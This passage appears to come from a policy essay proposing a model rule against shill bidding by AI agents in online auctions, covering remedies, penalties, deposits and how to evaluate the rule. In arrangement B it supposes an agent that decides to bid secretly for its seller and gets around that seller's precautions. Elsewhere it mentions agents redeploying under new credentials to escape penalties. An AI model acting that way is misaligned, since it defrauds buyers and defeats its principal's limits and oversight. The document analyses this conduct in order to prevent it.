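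> **5. The vendor's duty.** A vendor whose software bids for a buyer must run it only in that buyer's interest. The software may not exceed the buyer's limit or use private information from other customers. If the vendor also works for the seller, it must tell the buyer before the first bid.

The duty of loyalty follows Owens and Law. The disclosure requirement resembles the UK regulator's advice that a business using an AI agent to compare deals should reveal its links with suppliers. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* goes further and proposes labels, checked by outside auditors, that show whether a shopping agent favors affiliated sellers. All three proposals are about biased shopping advice and don't mention shill bids.

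Disclosure alone wouldn't help a watch buyer who clicked past the notice and paid $150 too much. The duty of loyalty also covers first-price auctions, where a vendor can be disloyal without inventing a rival bidder.

> 6. Records. Sellers who use agents, and vendors that bid for customers, must keep their instructions, limits and bid logs for three years. If someone destroys or withholds these records during an investigation, the operator may assume the records would have supported the case against that person.

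New South Wales also requires agents to keep bidder records for three years and forbids them to show those records to the seller. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which is about agents' access to platforms rather than shill bidding, proposes that agent providers keep logs and that platforms give reasons for suspending an agent. The adverse assumption prevents anyone from avoiding liability by deleting the evidence. It resembles a rule in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, under which the court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered. The assumption shouldn't apply to a private seller who lost a log before anyone asked for it.

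> 7. Remedies. If a hidden bid was probably the seller's, the buyer may cancel the purchase or pay the price the auction would have reached without that bid. The seller returns the extra money it received, the operator returns its fee on that money, and a vendor at fault covers any shortfall. The buyer keeps any greater rights under the law.

The price of the watch falls from $960 to $810. The seller returns $135 and the operator returns $15, so neither profits from the hidden bid. This is the German method, but a buyer can still ask a court for Kershen's harsher one.

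The seller has to pay even if a vendor placed the bid. American courts already treat auctioneers' shills this way, according to Kershen. If an auctioneer secretly uses a shill to earn a bigger commission, the buyer can cancel the sale even if the seller is innocent, because the seller chose the auctioneer and would otherwise keep the profit. The seller can then make a claim against the auctioneer.

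> 8. Penalties. A seller who took reasonable precautions owes only the refund. A careless seller also pays a fine for each lot. If the seller knew about the bids, the fine is larger and the operator excludes the seller personally. Vendors face the same scale. The operator may take refunds and fines from deposits and withheld payouts.

Reasonable precautions would include telling the agent never to bid on the seller's own lots and blocking it from opening accounts. Fines apply to each lot so that they grow with the seller's gain.

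### Penalties that survive redeployment

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an agent that escapes punishment by copying itself under new credentials to a "phoenix company", which closes to avoid its debts and starts again under another name. Excluding the principal deals with this because it covers every agent they run, including ones they haven't started yet. The exclusion should also cover companies the principal controls and anyone who knowingly bids for them. It works only when the operator knows who the principal is.

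Withholding payouts also works when the seller redeploys the agent, because a new agent doesn't release the money. The operator would hold $864 from the $960 watch sale, enough to cover the $135 refund the seller owes and leave $729 for fines. The hold can't be long, since honest sellers need their money too. A week might be reasonable for most sales, with a longer hold only when the operator can give the seller a specific reason.

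A deposit from the bidder can work even if nobody proves who the seller's accomplice is. If the chance of detection is 5 percent and the average gain is $30 per lot, the bidder must stand to lose a deposit of more than $600 to deter shill bidding. When the operator had strong evidence against an account, it would freeze the deposit and ask the account holder to prove their identity and explain where the money came from. An honest bidder could usually do this, but someone who used an invented name would have to reveal themselves or give up the deposit.

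The operator needs to require a separate deposit for each lot or limit how many lots one deposit covers. If a hidden bidder used a single $600 deposit on ten lots, the chance of getting caught at least once would be about 40 percent. The expected loss would be $241, less than the expected gain of $300.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of AI agents, arrives at much smaller deposits. It calculates that an agent's deposit must be about 3.8 times the profit from cheating, assuming an 80.5 percent chance of detection and a penalty of one-third of the deposit. If the chance of detection were 5 percent, the same penalty would require a deposit of about $1,800 to deter cheating for a $30 profit. *AgentCity* also proposes a registration deposit of 10 percent of a job's value, so that an attacker with ten false identities must deposit the job's full value. But a shill may need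 only one identity, which would require a registration deposit of $96 for a $960 watch.

### What deposits do to honest bidders

A refundable deposit costs little for a bidder with money to spare. Locking up $600 for a week costs about $1.15 at 10 percent annual interest. But someone who has saved exactly $1,000 for a watch can't also put down $600, and a new dealer bidding on ten watches would need $6,000 in deposits. These bidders would leave or bid less, which would hurt sellers too.

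*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a related problem in which an agent builds a reputation that brings in business, and can either stay honest or take its customers' money and start again. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but also more to steal. A larger stake (money the agent forfeits for cheating) can offset the growing temptation, but makes honest work more expensive. In a simplified version where reputation changes very slowly, the stake offsets the temptation only if locking up a dollar for one period costs less than 1 − β, where β is the value today of a dollar of income next period. If β is 0.95, the cost must be below 5 cents. This threshold doesn't carry over directly to shill bidders, who aren't service providers, but the model supports paying interest on deposits, which lowers the cost for honest people without reducing what a cheat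 can lose.

An operator could spare most bidders the deposit by requiring it only above $200 and letting bidders verify their identity instead. A verified nominee would then avoid the deposit, but the operator could still require one from a verified bidder who keeps bidding on the same seller's lots and losing. Better detection would also help small bidders, since a deposit of just over $75 would be enough if the operator caught 40 percent of hidden bids.

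Wrongful forfeiture is a serious risk because honest bidders far outnumber shills. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bidders are shills and the operator catches five of them. If it also wrongly takes the deposit of one in every thousand honest bidders, about ten honest people lose $600 each, twice the number of shills caught. The operator should never take a deposit without evidence of a hidden link or a false identity. Forfeited money should go to overcharged buyers first and then to a fund the operator doesn't control, so it doesn't profit from its own mistakes.

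Courts may also limit what an operator can take. American and British courts can refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the interest it protects, and a $600 forfeiture for a $150 overcharge would be open to challenge on that ground. A regulator with statutory power to set fines would have more freedom.

A deposit also shouldn't cap the seller's liability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes a "digital peculium", a registered fund or insurance policy behind each agent. The name comes from Roman law, which limited an owner's liability for a slave's business dealings to the value of a set fund. If a $600 deposit worked as such a cap, a seller could treat $600 as the most that cheating could cost.

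### Fees in smart-contract auctions

Some designs charge for bidding instead of taking a deposit. An auction run by a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out an agreement automatically, can deduct money from each bidder. One early proposal charged a flat 2 percent of every bid. *Shill Bidding Prevention in Decentralized Auctions Using Smart Contracts* adds its score-based penalty to the same 2 percent, with a maximum penalty rate of 5 percent.

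In a test auction with two shill accounts and two honest bidders, the price rose from a reserve of 2 ether to 3.06. Costs of 0.85 ether reduced the seller's gain from 1.06 to 0.21. The study concludes that this removes the motive for shill bidding, but the seller still made a profit. The honest bidder who lost the auction paid about 0.17 ether in fees.

The fees would be even weaker against a seller who makes fewer bids. A hidden account that jumped straight to $950 in the watch auction would pay $47.50 at a 5 percent rate, while the seller would gain $135. The scoring formula is also public, and according to the study, shills could adapt to it. A refundable deposit seems fairer, because an honest bidder who loses gets the money back.

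### The four arrangements under the rule

| Arrangement | Does the model rule forbid it? | What happens to the buyer's extra $150? | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the seller orders secret bids | Yes | The seller returns $135 and the operator $15 | Larger fine, loss of any deposit, and exclusion of the seller |
| B: the agent decides to bid secretly | Yes, because its bids count as the seller's | The same | None if the seller took precautions, a fine if careless, and the same as A if the seller knew |
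| C: a vendor bids for buyers but favors the seller | Yes, because the vendor must be loyal to each buyer | The same, and the vendor covers any shortfall | A fine on the vendor for each lot, and exclusion if it acted knowingly |
| D: the agent bids openly for the seller | No, if it labels its bids and stays within the stated limit | No refund, because the buyer knew whose bids they were | None |

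The refund is the same in A, B and C because the buyer loses the same amount in each. Arrangement B is the hardest to judge fairly. If the seller took both precautions but the agent found a way around them, the seller would return $135 and face no penalty. If the seller saw the workaround in the log and used the same agent for the next watch, the rule would treat the second sale like arrangement A.

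In arrangement D, the operator could automatically reject any labeled bid above the stated limit. Detection is much less certain in A and C, where someone must find the hidden link or check the vendor's logs.

### Measuring whether it works

An operator could first try the rule in a simulation. *Diagon* (2026) offers a programmable testbed for rules in markets where AI agents hire each other, and recommends following up with field tests. A similar testbed could show whether agents with a sales target learn to avoid a deposit, though *Diagon* wasn't built for shill bidding.

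The measures below are more useful for judging the rule than the number of suspensions, which can rise either because detection has improved or because shill bidding has become more common. The numerical limits are illustrative, and the operator should set its own before the rule starts so that it can't change them afterward.

| Measure | How to collect it | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
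| Lots with hidden bids | Investigate a random sample, with the same method each year | No clear fall after a year |
| Share of hidden bids caught | Place test shills in auctions with volunteers | So few caught that the expected penalty is below the average gain |
| Return of excluded sellers | Compare new accounts, payment details and goods with past cases | More than one in five back within 90 days |
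| Money returned to buyers | Compare refunds with proven overcharges | Less than 90 percent returned within a month |
| Wrongful forfeitures | Recheck a sample of cases, including ones nobody appealed | More honest bidders than shills lose deposits |
| Effect on honest bidders | Count newcomers and people who leave at the deposit step | Buyers and sellers lose more from the rule than from the shill bidding it prevents |

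The first measure is the most important and the most expensive. If hidden bids affect 1 percent of lots and the rule cuts that to 0.5 percent, the operator would have to investigate about 4,700 lots before the change and another 4,700 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A small marketplace can't afford this, but a regulator could pool samples from several. The regulator could also check whether sellers excluded from one site have moved to another, which would look like success to the first site's operator.

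The Regulatory Review's article proposes that laws on AI shopping agents expire after a set period unless lawmakers renew them. This approach would suit deposits because they burden honest bidders from the first day and their benefit is uncertain. An operator could have the deposit requirement expire after two years unless the random investigations show that hidden bidding has fallen.
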